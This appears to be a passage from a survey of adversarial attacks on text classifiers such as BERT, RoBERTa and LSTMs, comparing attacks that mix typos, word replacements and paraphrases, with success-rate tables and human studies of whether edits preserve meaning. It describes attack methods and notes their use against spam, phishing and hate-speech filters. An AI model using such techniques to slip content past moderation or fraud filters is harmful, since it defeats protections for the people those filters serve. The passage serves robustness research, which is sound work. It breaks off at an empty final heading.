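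Mathai, Khare and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Black-Box Attacks On Text Classifiers Using Multi-Objective Genetic Optimization*, measured what typos contribute to their attack by running it with word replacement alone and with word replacement plus typos.

The attack uses a separate sentence encoder to pick out important words, without querying the victim, and looks up their close neighbours in a word embedding. From these it builds a population of 64 edited texts. In each of up to 60 rounds, it makes further changes to the texts and swaps parts between promising ones. It rates the results on how much they change the classifier's score, how many words remain in the same position and how similar the meaning is. The NSGA-II algorithm then keeps texts that strike different compromises among these aims. A population reduces the risk of blocking, because the search can keep "Spotless" and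 "Perfcet" in separate texts and develop both.

In the combined version, half of the population contains only word replacements. The other half also has typos in fewer than 10% of the words, made by swapping neighbouring letters or replacing a letter with one next to it on the keyboard. The algorithm develops the two halves separately and pools the results, so it works like two parallel attacks, only one of which mixes edits.

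Mathai and colleagues tested two sources of further word changes, the embedding and a model that learned to reproduce sentences but sometimes changes a word or two. The attacked classifiers are LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, that read characters, whole words or both (ELMo). The table lists success rates for word changes alone, then for word changes and typos together.

| Data and victim | Embedding | Rewriting model |
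|---|---|---|
| SST-2, characters | 52.6% → 70.8% | 63.7% → 73.7% |
| SST-2, words | 37.1% → 61.4% | 47.4% → 63.5% |
| SST-2, ELMo | 28.2% → 57.7% | 39.8% → 59.8% |
| IMDB, characters | 30.1% → 37.5% | 34.8% → 39.5% |
| IMDB, words | 19.7% → 41.3% | 23.6% → 42.7% |
| IMDB, ELMo | 17.3% → 26.2% | 22.7% → 27.2% |

Adding typos to word replacements helps in all 12 comparisons. The median gain is about 20 points when the replacements come from the embedding and 13 when they come from the rewriting model. The rewriting model produces better replacements, which raises the success rate of replacing words alone by 4 to 12 points and leaves less for typos to add. Part of the benefit of mixing therefore comes from making up for weak word replacements.

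Both versions use the same population size and maximum number of rounds, so extra queries probably don't explain the gain, but Mathai and colleagues don't report query counts. They also don't report how many words the version without typos changed, so the combined version may have changed more words.

The experiment has no typo-only version of the combined attack, so the closest comparison is DeepWordBug, which makes only character edits. On SST-2 with the word-based LSTM, DeepWordBug succeeds on 52.2% of texts, more than word replacement alone (47.4%) but less than the combined attack (63.5%). The combined attack beats DeepWordBug on all six victims and changes fewer words, about 2 per SST-2 text compared with 6. But DeepWordBug also uses a simpler search, so the difference doesn't isolate the benefit of adding word replacement to typos.

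The success rates may be too high. The reported accuracy after each attack always equals 100% minus the success rate, even though the classifiers already made errors on unedited texts. For example, the character-based LSTM has 75.3% accuracy on SST-2 before the attack and 26.3% after it. From these accuracies, the success rate would be 65.0%, not 73.7%. The same correction would lower the rate for word edits alone to 51.7%, so the gain from adding typos would rise from 10 points to 13.

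### Paraphrased sentences followed by word replacement

Lei and colleagues combine sentence paraphrasing with word replacement. A paraphrasing model generates up to 15 versions of each sentence, and a filter removes those that differ too much in meaning. A greedy search then inserts the version that most increases the target label's score. It stops when this score reaches 70% or when it has replaced the permitted share of sentences, which is 20% for news and Yelp reviews and 60% for emails.

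If the score is still too low, the attack then replaces words in the paraphrased text. It uses the classifier's gradients to find the five most influential words and tests combinations of substitutes. This could avoid the failure in the example above, because the search would compare "Spotless showing" with "Perfcet perfromance" before keeping either. But with 15 substitutes for each of the five words, there are up to about a million combinations.

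This attack is closer to a stacked perturbation than to a full mixed search. A search chooses the edits at each stage, but the attack can't return to sentences after it has started on words, and it never compares a paraphrase with a word replacement.

The main comparison is between Lei and colleagues' joint attack and an older greedy attack that only replaces words. They gave both attacks the same word substitutes, but let the older one change 50% of the words and their own only 20%. The joint attack reduced accuracy further in five of six cases. The exception was an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, whose accuracy fell to 30.0% under the joint attack and 29.2% under the older one. Lei and colleagues conclude that joint paraphrasing is much more effective than replacing words alone, but their attack also searches for word replacements differently, so the gain may not come only from combining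 kinds of edit.

Another of their experiments helps to separate the two changes by comparing the two word searches without sentence paraphrasing. It uses a word-based convolutional network and allows up to 20% of the words to change. The last column of the table gives the joint attack's ASR on the same network, calculated from the accuracies before and after the attack.

| Data | Words only, older search | Words only, new search | Sentences, then words |
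|---|---|---|---|
| News | 28.4% | 45.4% | 62.0% |
| Emails | 24.9% | 45.3% | 51.0% |
| Yelp | 45.0% | 55.9% | 75.3% |

The new word search added 11 to 20 points, and sentence paraphrasing added a further 6 to 19. Improving the word search therefore helped about as much as adding a second kind of edit. Paraphrasing helped least on emails, even though the attack could rewrite three times as large a share of their sentences.

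These differences are approximate. The older search succeeds on about 24% of news texts in the main comparison, where it can change up to half the words, and on 28% here, where it can change only up to a fifth. A larger limit shouldn't make the search weaker, so the two experiments may differ in other ways. The victim model also used dropout during the tests, which randomly switches off some of its units and adds noise to the results.

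Paraphrasing helps most when the attacker can replace few words. On Yelp reviews with the LSTM, replacing up to 10% of the words succeeds on about 5% of texts. Paraphrasing up to 60% of the sentences first raises the success rate to almost 60%. The combined attack also involves much more editing, so the increase doesn't measure the benefit of mixing kinds of edit alone.

### Insertions, merges and phrases

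CLARE chooses among replacing, inserting and merging words, as described above. MAYA chooses between replacing single words and paraphrasing constituents (grammatical units such as noun phrases and clauses).

Lei, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Phrase-level Textual Adversarial Attack with Label Preservation*, tested both on BERT classifiers, together with TextFooler and their own attack, PLAT. PLAT uses a parser to find phrases of limited size and ranks them by how much masking each one lowers the correct label's score. A language model then fills the gap with a new phrase, which may have a different length. Since a phrase can be a single word, the same procedure covers both words and phrases.

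The table gives success rates and then the edit distance, which is the minimum number of word edits relative to the length of the text.

| Attack | Edits | Yelp | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Replaced words | 94.5%, 0.11 | 65.5%, 0.29 |
| CLARE | Replaced, inserted and merged words | about 97%, 0.07 | 68.0%, 0.09 |
| MAYA | Replaced words, paraphrased constituents | 97.0%, 0.43 | 94.2%, 0.64 |
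| PLAT | Replaced phrases and words | 98.4%, 0.17 | 95.7%, 0.34 |

CLARE succeeds slightly more often than TextFooler on two datasets. Its advantage is larger on MNLI (86.2% compared with 58.6%) and QNLI (82.6% compared with 57.8%), where the task is to judge how two texts are related. CLARE's edit distance is lower on all four datasets, so more editing can't explain these gains.

CLARE's gains over TextFooler could, however, come from the source of its words. CLARE's language model suggests words that fit the surrounding text, while TextFooler looks up each word in an embedding. BERT-Attack is a closer comparison because it also uses a language model but can only replace words. CLARE succeeded more often than BERT-Attack on fact checking in the 2024 competition, but the two attacks also differ in their search and their checks. To isolate the benefit of insertions and merges, researchers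 have to compare CLARE with a replacement-only version of it under the same limits.

MAYA beats TextFooler by 29 points on AG News, but its edit distance is more than twice as large, so the gain can't be credited to the choice between words and constituents. PLAT gains about as much with only slightly more editing than TextFooler, but it considers 5,000 candidates for each phrase. If most of them pass its filter, ranking them could take thousands of queries per phrase. Lei, Cao and colleagues found that the success rate on Yelp levelled off at about 500 candidates, and that adding more mainly reduced the amount of editing.

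They also ran PLAT on Yelp with TextFooler's word replacements in place of its own phrase replacements. Phr replacements had a higher success rate but nearly doubled the edit distance, from 0.09 to 0.17. The swap also changed the source of candidates from a language model to an embedding, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of unit size either.

### TextBugger and attacks with one kind of edit

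TextBugger tries both character and word edits on each important word and keeps the one that lowers the correct label's score most. It ranks the words only once, although each edit may make other words more important.

*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares TextBugger with attacks that use a single kind of edit. DeepWordBug and the paper's own attack, Charmer, edit characters, and TextFooler replaces words. The table gives success rates on BERT classifiers, then the average number of character edits in the successful texts. The last three tasks involve pairs of texts.

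| Task | TextBugger | DeepWordBug | TextFooler | Charmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 68.5%, 6.0 | 81.4%, 3.7 | 95.2%, 17.2 | 100%, 1.5 |
| AG News | 50.9%, 19.8 | 60.5%, 11.8 | 79.0%, 53.2 | 98.5%, 3.7 |
| MNLI | 85.4%, 4.2 | 84.9%, 2.3 | 92.3%, 9.8 | 100%, 1.1 |
| QNLI | 75.8%, 8.2 | 71.6%, 4.5 | 80.6%, 23.4 | 97.7%, 1.9 |
| RTE | 74.1%, 3.4 | 65.7%, 1.6 | 79.6%, 7.4 | 97.0%, 1.6 |

Although TextBugger can use both kinds of edit, it succeeds less often than TextFooler on every task and less often than DeepWordBug on two of the five. The pattern is the same with RoBERTa. Each attack ran with its own default settings, so these results don't show that access to word replacements weakened TextBugger. TextBugger's texts are on average more similar to the originals than DeepWordBug's, which suggests that a stricter similarity check prevents some successes.

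In Guo and colleagues' 2026 tests, TextBugger beat TextFooler only at the smaller query budgets, where having few candidates per word probably helps. These tests, too, compare complete algorithms, so they don't show how much TextBugger gains from mixing kinds of edit.

### Charmer

Charmer changes only characters, but it does better than every other attack, mixed or single-kind, in Abad Rocamora and colleagues' tests. It first puts a placeholder before, between and after a text's characters. Filling a placeholder inserts a character, and replacing a character with a placeholder deletes it, so a single operation covers insertion, deletion and replacement.

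Charmer ranks the positions in a text by trying a space at each one and measuring the effect on the classifier's scores. It then tries every character in the dataset's alphabet at the top 20 positions and keeps the most damaging change. If the label stays the same, Charmer ranks all the positions again and makes another change, up to a limit of 10 characters, or 20 for the longer AG News texts. The new ranking accounts for how earlier changes affect later ones, which TextBugger's fixed ranking can't do.

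Charmer succeeds on 96.9% to 100% of texts across five tasks against BERT and RoBERTa. Adding synonyms to its search could therefore raise the success rate by at most 3.1 points on these classifiers. Against the language model Llama 2-Chat, a faster version that uses only the best position succeeds on 93.5% to 97.1%, compared with 41.9% to 79.6% for TextBugger. In Lan and colleagues' 2026 tests, Charmer was the strongest single attack on Jev.

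The cost is a large number of queries. An average SST-2 sentence has about 214 positions, and the alphabet has 55 characters. Counting deletion as another option, each change takes about

214 + 20 × 56 = 1,334 queries.

Guo and colleagues' tests had budgets of 50 to 150 queries, too few for Charmer to finish ranking the positions in an average sentence. Even its faster version would need about 270 queries for one change. Charmer's results are therefore evidence for a single kind of edit only when the attacker can make many queries.

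They also depend on which character edits count as acceptable. Earlier work on defences against typos had imposed five limits on attackers, who couldn't change a word twice, change its first or last character, change words of fewer than four characters, or use anything except lower-case English letters. Abad Rocamora and colleagues lifted these limits one at a time for two defended BERT classifiers. One defence corrects the spelling before classification, and the other gives groups of similarly spelt words the same representation.

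| Limit lifted | Spelling correction | Grouped spellings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3% | 1.0% |
| Changing a word twice | 74.1% | 5.5% |
| Short words | 74.6% | 1.0% |
| Last character | 93.9% | 71.7% |
| First character | 98.6% | 88.9% |
| Lower-case letters only | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| All five | 100% | 100% |

Each time a limit is lifted, the same greedy search has more edits to choose from, and its success rate never falls. The failure in the "Perfcet" example is possible in principle, but in these tests it didn't outweigh the benefit of more options. Edits that use spaces are especially effective. For instance, when Charmer turns "charming" into "ch rming", the spelling corrector produces "cold running".

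With all five limits in place, Charmer succeeds on only 1.0% of the texts against grouped spellings, so a mixed search would have much more room to improve on it. A defence that only reverses misspellings wouldn't remove a synonym, because a synonym is already spelt correctly.

### Classifiers trained against one kind of edit

Mixing kinds of edit may also help against classifiers trained to resist a particular kind. Lei, Cao and colleagues attacked a BERT classifier of Yelp reviews that had a defence designed for word-level attacks. The defence cut TextFooler's success rate from 94.5% to 64.2%, but CLARE, with its three word operations, still succeeded on 92.5% of texts, MAYA on 98.6% and PLAT on 99.2%. The defence did force MAYA and PLAT to edit more, raising MAYA's edit distance from 0.43 to 0.57 and PLAT's from 0.17 to 0.28.

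Abad Rocamora and colleagues found that training against character edits gave no protection against word edits, and vice versa. Training BERT on SST-2 texts edited by Charmer, a character-level attack, reduced the success rate of single-character changes from 64.0% to 20.3%, but the success rate of TextFooler, a word-level attack, stayed at 95.2%. Training it instead on texts edited by TextGrad, another word-level attack, reduced TextFooler's rate to 71.4%, but single-character changes succeeded on 67.3% of texts, slightly more than without the training.

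An attacker who could run both attacks in full would succeed on at least 95.2% of texts against the classifier trained on character edits and at least 71.4% against the one trained on word edits. The two attacks weren't equally limited in these tests, because the character attack could make only one change and TextFooler could replace several words.

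## Do combined attacks still preserve the meaning of the text?

Combined attacks often change a text's meaning, but so do single attacks, and the human studies so far don't establish how much worse combining makes it. How well the meaning survives depends heavily on the kind of edit. In a 2024 competition, annotators found that replacing letters with look-alikes preserved the meaning of 99% of successfully attacked texts, while three attacks that replaced words preserved it in only 7% to 14%.

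### When the classifier is right to change its label

A change in the classifier's label is an error only if the correct label has stayed the same. In *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, Chen and colleagues give an example in which BERT-Attack turns "I love the way that it took chances" into "I hate the way that it took chances". The classifier's label changes from positive to negative, as it should, but the algorithm counts the attack as a success. In a similar case from *TCAB*, an attack replaces "amateurish" with "enthusiastic" in a negative review.

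The search tends to select edits that change the meaning, such as replacing "love" with "hate". This edit probably lowers the positive score more than any synonym of "love" would, because the classifier correctly treats "hate" as negative. Only the automatic similarity check can reject such edits, and a combined attack has more chances to find one that the check misses because it can choose from more kinds of edit.

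An attack that preserves a text's correct label may still change its meaning. If an attack changes a review to praise the music instead of the acting, the review is still positive but makes a different claim. The reverse can also happen. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, imagine a classifier that separates modern from early modern English. Changing "why" to "wherefore" preserves the meaning of a passage but can change its correct label.

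When an attack stacks several kinds of edit, each kind adds to the risk of changing the text's meaning, because every edit stays in the final text. If each of three kinds of edit preserved the label 90% of the time, independently of the others, all three together would preserve it about 73% of the time. Attackers have a reason to accept this risk, because attacks succeed more often when they make more edits. *TextGrad* (2022) describes a gradient-based attack that succeeded on 32% of short film reviews when it could change 5% of the words, and on 96% when it could change 30%.

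Evidence is mixed on whether additional edits change the correct label. Chen and colleagues found that larger perturbations mostly made examples less valid. But *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) found no correlation between the share of words changed and whether people still gave a review its original label. However, more changes made the reviews less clear and less faithful to the original meaning. One likely reason for the difference is that a single word such as "hate" can reverse a review's sentiment, while many changes to less important words leave it unchanged.

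### False passes along a fallback chain

Mistakes by the automatic check accumulate in a fallback chain, even though edits don't, because the chain stops at the first text that fools the classifier and passes the check, even if the check was wrong to pass it.

Suppose three attacks, A, B and C, run in turn on 1,000 texts. On 5% of the texts it tries, each attack produces an invalid example that passes the check. A also finds valid examples for 55% of the texts. The remaining texts are harder, so B finds valid examples for only 10% of those it tries, and C for 5%.

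| Attack | Texts tried | Valid successes | Invalid successes | Invalid share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 550 | 50 | 8% |
| B | 400 | 40 | 20 | 33% |
| C | 340 | 17 | 17 | 50% |
| Whole chain | 1,000 | 607 | 87 | 13% |

The share of successes that are invalid rises from 8% for the first attack to 50% for the last, even though the check is equally reliable throughout, because valid examples become rarer without false passes becoming rarer too. If a text has no valid adversarial example within the limits, the chance of a false success grows from 5% with one attack to about 14% (1 − 0.95³) with three.

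The growth depends on these assumptions. If false passes came mostly from texts that are easy to attack, A would produce many of them and the later attacks would produce fewer. Running one attack repeatedly carries the same risk as running a chain of different attacks. An attacker with a better check could also benefit from having several candidates. In *DecisionRobust*, for example, the gain from combining attacks was larger after two language models had checked the edits.

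However, language models make mistakes when checking edits. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) tested two language-model judges on edited texts, some with deliberate errors. Garbled texts and texts with changed occupations passed both judges at most 10% of the time, but texts with minor factual changes passed 52% to 88% of the time, partly because the rules allowed such changes. On a set of restaurant reviews, the judges also rejected half of the edits that people had labeled correct. Even if a judge wrongly passed only 10% of bad edits, an attacker making three independent attempts would have a 27% chance of getting at least one past it.

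The rate may also be higher on attacked texts than on the ordinary texts used to test a judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges that assess whether chatbot answers are harmful could do well on ordinary data but fail on answers produced by attacks. Judging harm is a different task from judging whether two texts mean the same thing, but an attack can distort the text in both.

### The manual check in the 2024 competition

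Evidence that combined attacks change meaning comes from a competition that Lewoniewski and colleagues entered as team OpenFact. Their automatic semantic similarity scores ranged from 0.68 to 0.86 across the tasks with the RoBERTa classifier, but human annotators judged that only 11% of the examples they checked had kept their meaning.

The 11% comes from fact checking alone, where the automatic score was 0.82. Przybyła, Wu and colleagues (2024) state in the organisers' report, *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6*, that the team used CLARE for this task, and the submission's scores match those of CLARE run alone. CLARE is a mixed search, not a fallback chain, so the 11% doesn't show what happens to meaning along a chain.

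The organisers drew 100 successful examples from each of the six teams' attacks on the RoBERTa fact checker. One participant and one organiser compared each edited text with its original, with the differences highlighted, and labelled the edit "meaning preserved", "meaning changed" or "no sense". A third annotator settled disagreements. The first two annotators agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

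| Team | Edits | Success score | Automatic similarity | Meaning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SINAI | Look-alike letters | 0.50 | 0.89 | 99% |
| MMU_NLP | Replaced characters or words | 0.68 | 0.78 | 96% |
| TurQUaz | Look-alike letters, split words and other character edits | 1.00 | 0.75 | 62% |
| Palöri | Replaced words | 1.00 | 0.68 | 14% |
| OpenFact | Replaced, inserted and merged words | 1.00 | 0.82 | 11% |
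| TextTrojaners | Replaced and removed words | 1.00 | 0.84 | 7% |

Lewoniewski and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between the automatic and human judgements. BLEURT, the model that calculates the similarity score, may be less sensitive than people to changes in meaning. It also splits long texts into sentences and averages their scores, while annotators judge the text as a whole. If five unchanged sentences each score 1.0 and a sixth, with its claim reversed, scores 0.4, the average is still 0.9.

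BLEURT and the annotators rank the teams very differently, and averaging can't easily explain why. BLEURT gives TextTrojaners a higher score than MMU_NLP, although the annotators found that MMU_NLP preserved the meaning far more often. The metric seems to penalise strange spellings that people can read and to miss fluent changes of fact. A chain with a similarity threshold of 0.8 would therefore accept a typical text from TextTrojaners and reject one from TurQUaz.

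Lewoniewski and colleagues also examined a sample of individual edits made by their methods and found that only about 15% fully preserved the meaning. About half of the edits introduced false information, for example by changing "Teck was a professional athlete" to "Teck was a professional maid". About a quarter reversed a statement, as when "Grease did not have a soundtrack" became "Grease did include a soundtrack". Another 10% lost the meaning for other reasons, such as missing information, stray French words or nonsense.

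These errors matter especially in fact checking, where the classifier decides whether evidence supports a claim. If the evidence mentions a soundtrack, it refutes the original claim about *Grease* and supports the edited one, so the correct label changes. But changing a fact doesn't always change the correct label. If a person was an athlete, the claim that they were a singer is false, and it remains false when "singer" becomes "maid". The share of examples that kept their correct label could therefore be well above 11%.

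Lewoniewski and colleagues point out that their examples have about six sentences on average, so changing one sentence can leave most of a text intact. This argument would be stronger for a task such as detecting biased news, where the label depends on the style of the whole article.

### Human judgements of single attacks

Single attacks also had poor results when independent researchers tested them. In 2019, *Is BERT Really Robust?* reported that people gave TextFooler's edited sentences the same labels as the originals in 92% of cases for film reviews and 85% for pairs of sentences. A year later, Morris and colleagues asked people whether edits had preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and a genetic attack averaged 2.70, both below the minimum of 4 that the researchers proposed. In one of TextFooler's edits, "a riveting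 and surprisingly romantic ride" became "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

The two results are compatible because the first concerns labels and the second concerns meaning. Dyrmishi and colleagues' 2023 survey supports this reading. People gave the correct sentiment label to 85.9% of the reviews edited by TextFooler, close to the 88.8% for unedited reviews.

Morris and colleagues then made TextFooler's checks stricter by raising the minimum similarity to 0.9 for word pairs and 0.98 for sentences, and by adding a grammar checker. The average rating for preserving meaning on IMDB film reviews rose from 3.41 to 4.06, but the attack success rate fell from 85.0% to 13.9%. On Yelp, success fell from 93.2% to 5.3%. Some of the lost successes may have been valid, since strict thresholds also reject some good edits.

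The stricter checks also changed how the researchers interpreted earlier comparisons. TextFooler had seemed stronger than the genetic attack, but it had used a looser threshold for word similarity. When both methods faced the same checks, the genetic search succeeded slightly more often, at 95.0% versus 91.1% under TextFooler's original checks and 12.0% versus 10.6% under the strict ones.

Dyrmishi and colleagues covered more attacks than earlier studies. They asked 378 people about reviews edited by nine word-level attacks, all of which had misled a DistilBERT sentiment classifier. The participants gave 28.1% of the edited reviews a label that differed from the original one. However, they also mislabelled 11.2% of the unedited reviews. If the same error rate applies to edited reviews, the attacks reversed the sentiment of a share q, where

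0.888 × (1 − q) + 0.112 × q = 0.719,

which gives q ≈ 22%. The share affected would be larger if some edits made the sentiment unclear instead of reversing it.

People correctly labelled 84% to 88% of the reviews from the four best attacks, but only 55.4% of those from CLARE, barely more than they would have by guessing. The figure for BERT-Attack, which can only replace words, was 71.1%. CLARE's insertions and merges may do additional harm, but the two attacks also use different checks. BAE, another attack that takes words from a language model, also scored 55.4%.

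Chen and colleagues reported in 2023 that 25.5% of examples were valid when the attack used words that fit the context, 20.0% when it used synonyms and 31.5% when it used typos. These rates are harder to compare with those in the survey because Chen and colleagues considered changes in meaning as well as the label, which helps explain why their rates are so much lower.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues cite the other figure, that 56.5% of attacks changed the meaning, in their 2024 paper on Charmer to argue that character edits preserve meaning better. They attribute it to Hou and colleagues, who introduced TextGrad in 2022, so it describes one gradient-based attack, not word-level attacks in general. The competition supports the claim about character edits for look-alike letters, but Chen and colleagues' 31.5% for typos shows that a heavily misspelt text can lose its meaning too.

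### Human studies of combined attacks

Few human studies compare a combined attack with a single one. In *Towards Variable-Length Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2021), annotators compared examples from an attack that can change a text's length with examples from one that only replaces words, and rated the first set closer to the originals in meaning and grammar. Allowing more kinds of edit can therefore help preserve meaning, perhaps because the attack doesn't have to replace a word when no substitute fits. But the study compared two complete attacks, so the difference may come partly from how they choose words.

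Lei, Cao and colleagues asked 60 volunteers to rate examples from PLAT, CLARE and MAYA side by side. All three attacks mix text units or edit operations, so none can serve as a single-edit baseline.

Some combined attacks have done well in human evaluations that did not compare them with single attacks. *SemAttack* (2022) tested the version of its attack that uses all its sources of substitute words. People chose the correct label for 93.9% of edited Yelp reviews, about 2 points less often than for unedited ones. The test used only 50 reviews of each kind, too few to rule out a moderately larger loss. In Lei and colleagues' 2018 study, five evaluators labelled texts with paraphrased sentences and replaced words about as well as the originals. These results show that a combined attack can preserve labels, but not whether it does so as often as the best single attack.

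The closest comparison in the 2024 competition is between SINAI, which used only look-alike letters, and TurQUaz, which used a genetic algorithm to combine them with split words and other character edits. TurQUaz's attacks succeeded twice as often but preserved the meaning less often. Przybyła and colleagues attribute the loss of meaning to the split words, which sometimes made a text unreadable or changed its meaning.

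### Edits that readers notice

One objection to strict standards is that real evaders often don't need to hide their edits. A spammer needs the recipient to understand the advertisement, and someone posting insults needs the victim to understand them. Morris and colleagues give the example of people who share illegal PDF files. Readers know that someone has altered the document and don't mind, as long as they can still use it. Chen and colleagues likewise don't require edits to be imperceptible when they measure robustness.

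Other attackers need their text to look genuine. Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that awkward language can ruin a phishing email or a fake news story. In their survey, people suspected that a computer had altered 60.3% of the edited reviews, compared with 21.4% of the originals. Suspicion grew with the share of changed words, so a combined attack that makes many edits is especially likely to arouse suspicion. The competition organisers note that readers may refuse to engage with a message written in strangely shaped letters, even if its meaning is intact.

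The appropriate standard therefore depends on what the edited text is for.

| Use | What has to survive |
|---|---|
| Spam, insults or pirated documents | A message that readers can understand |
| Phishing or fake news | The message and a natural appearance |
| Plagiarised essays | The meaning and correct grammar |
| Measuring a classifier's errors or retraining it | The correct label |

The hate-speech attack that removed all spaces and added "love" passes the first standard if people can still read the insult, but it fails the second. An example that says the opposite of the original fails all four. A spam message that gets past the filter but no longer advertises anything doesn't help the spammer.

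### The gain on valid examples only

*Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) uses human judgements to estimate a "real" attack success rate, which counts only edits that readers accept as having the same meaning. If S is an attack's measured success rate and v is the share of its successes that are valid, the corrected rate is S × v. The gain from combining attacks then becomes

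valid gain = S(chain) × v(chain) − max [S(i) × v(i)],

where i runs over the single attacks.

In the example with 1,000 texts, the chain's measured success rate is 69.4% and A's is 60.0%, an apparent gain of 9.4 points. If only valid examples are counted, the rates are 60.7% and 55.0%, so the gain falls to 5.7 points.

The correction can also change which attack is best. In the competition, OpenFact's success score of 1.00 on the RoBERTa fact checker becomes 11% after the correction, while MMU_NLP's 0.68 becomes 65%. TurQUaz's lead over SINAI shrinks from 50 points to about 12. The margin of error on that smaller lead is about 11 points because the annotators checked only 100 examples from each team.

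A chain that starts with the best single attack and gives it the full query budget can't produce fewer valid successes than that attack alone, apart from random variation. Other chains can, because an early attack may end the chain with a text that passes as a success without preserving the meaning. On SST-2 with zero-shot Qwen2.5, for example, the *OASIS* chain had a success rate of 48.7%, only slightly above the 47.2% for LimeAttack, which isn't in the chain. If 90% of LimeAttack's successes were valid, about 87% of the chain's successes would have to be valid to match it.

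Small random samples are too imprecise for such close cases. With 100 examples from each attack, a valid share of 90% has a margin of error of about 6 points. Checking only the texts where the outcomes differ is more efficient. If a chain begins with the best single attack, these texts are the successes that the later attacks add, so the example requires checking 94 texts instead of 694.

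## Which classifier architectures are more sensitive, and why?

Bag-of-words models and older neural networks are usually more sensitive to edits than BERT-type models. But BERT-type models differ greatly from one another, and a classifier that resists one kind of edit may fail almost completely under another. The gain from combining attacks is not consistently larger for any one architecture.

### Families of classifiers

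A bag-of-words model counts the words in a text and ignores their order. It often uses TF-IDF weights, which give more importance to words that are rare in the collection. An algorithm such as a random forest or XGBoost, both of which combine many decision trees, then uses the weighted counts to assign a label. The model treats "Perfcet" and "Perfect" as unrelated words, and it ignores any word that did not occur in the training data.

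Convolutional networks such as WordCNN detect informative patterns in short runs of words. Recurrent networks such as WordLSTM process a text word by word and carry information forward. Many of these networks look up whole words in a fixed vocabulary, but some process individual characters instead.

Transformer encoders such as BERT interpret each part of a text in the context of the rest. Users fine-tune the pre-trained models on labelled examples. Besides DistilBERT and ModernBERT, the family includes RoBERTa, which had more pre-training than BERT, and DeBERTa, which represents a word's content and position separately. These models split rare words into subwords. "Perfcet" might become "per", "fc" and "et", which gives the model more information than a single unknown word would.

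Language models that generate text, such as Qwen2.5, can also serve as classifiers.

BERT and WordLSTM differ in architecture, tokenization, pre-training and size, so comparing their attack success rates doesn't show which of these causes any difference.

### Different tasks in one comparison

A difference in attack success between two classifiers means little unless both perform the same task and face the same attack. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models*, a 2025 paper, reports results for BERT and RoBERTa on different tasks and under different attacks. BERT classified the sentiment of film reviews from SST-2, and TextFooler succeeded on 93.75% of the texts. RoBERTa answered questions from SQuAD v2, a reading test based on Wikipedia articles, and BERT-Attack never succeeded against it.

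Neither model worked well before the attack. BERT's accuracy was 48% on a task with two labels, about what guessing would achieve. RoBERTa answered 7 of 20 questions correctly, so BERT-Attack had only seven attempts. All seven failed, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the success rate of 0% to about 41%. These figures barely support the conclusion that RoBERTa is exceptionally resilient.

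### BERT against convolutional and recurrent networks

In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026) tested WordCNN, WordLSTM and BERT against the same three attacks: BAE, A2T and their own GAversary. BAE takes substitute words from a BERT language model, and A2T takes them from a word embedding. GAversary is a genetic algorithm that picks words at random and searches a word embedding for substitutes that fit the four words on either side. It keeps the candidate that moves the classifier's score furthest towards the wrong label.

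The table gives attack success rates calculated from the accuracies before and after each attack.

| Data and victim | BAE | A2T | GAversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, WordCNN | 64% | 42% | 92% |
| Film reviews, WordLSTM | 68% | 50% | 91% |
| Film reviews, BERT | 57% | 29% | 77% |
| AG News, WordCNN | 19% | 10% | 38% |
| AG News, WordLSTM | 20% | 15% | 32% |
| AG News, BERT | 14% | 13% | 23% |

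BERT is the least sensitive in five of the six comparisons. The exception is A2T on AG News, where WordCNN's accuracy falls slightly less (from 91.6% to 82.2%) than BERT's (from 95.1% to 82.9%). BERT is still more accurate after that attack, but only because it started higher. Of the two older networks, WordLSTM is more sensitive to BAE and A2T, and WordCNN is more sensitive to GAversary.

GAversary changes nearly twice as many words as the other attacks and has no similarity check, so some of its successes may be on texts whose correct label also changed.

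Older results also show that BERT is less sensitive. *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier* (Yuan, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) tested attacks that could change up to 30% of the words in a text. On AG News, PWWS succeeded on 76% of texts against convolutional networks, 64% against LSTMs and 33% against BERT. A genetic attack succeeded on 89%, 81% and 66%, respectively.

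Lewoniewski and colleagues collected figures from the 2024 competition for eight standard attacks on five misinformation tasks. The attacks had a higher success score against the BiLSTM than against BERT in 39 of the 40 cases. The exception was the paraphraser SCPN on fact checking, which changed BERT's decision more often than the BiLSTM's (0.90 compared with 0.75).

### RoBERTa under a stronger attack

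RoBERTa, the competition's third classifier, looked more robust than BERT against BERT-Attack. The table shows success scores for standard BERT-Attack, followed by those for CLARE where the team ran it.

| Task | BERT | BiLSTM | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 0.69 → 0.97 | 0.80 → 0.94 | 0.39 → 0.93 |
| Fact checking | 0.78 → 1.00 | 0.86 → 0.98 | 0.79 → 1.00 |
| COVID-19 claims | 0.75 → 0.91 | 0.85 → 0.91 | 0.70 → 0.99 |
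| Biased news | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| Rumours | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.41 |

With BERT-Attack, RoBERTa has the lowest score on every task except fact checking, where it ties with BERT. With CLARE, the gap between the most and least sensitive classifiers on propaganda shrinks from 41 points to 4, and RoBERTa becomes the most sensitive of the three on COVID-19 claims.

RoBERTa's advantage on propaganda therefore came mostly from resisting one attack. The same happened with Charmer, which hardly ever failed against BERT or RoBERTa. Once an attack nearly always succeeds, it can't reveal differences between classifiers. A stronger attack doesn't always narrow the gap, though. In Singh and colleagues' tests on film reviews, BAE's success rate was 7 points higher against WordCNN than against BERT, and GAversary's was 16 points higher.

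### Fraudulent text messages

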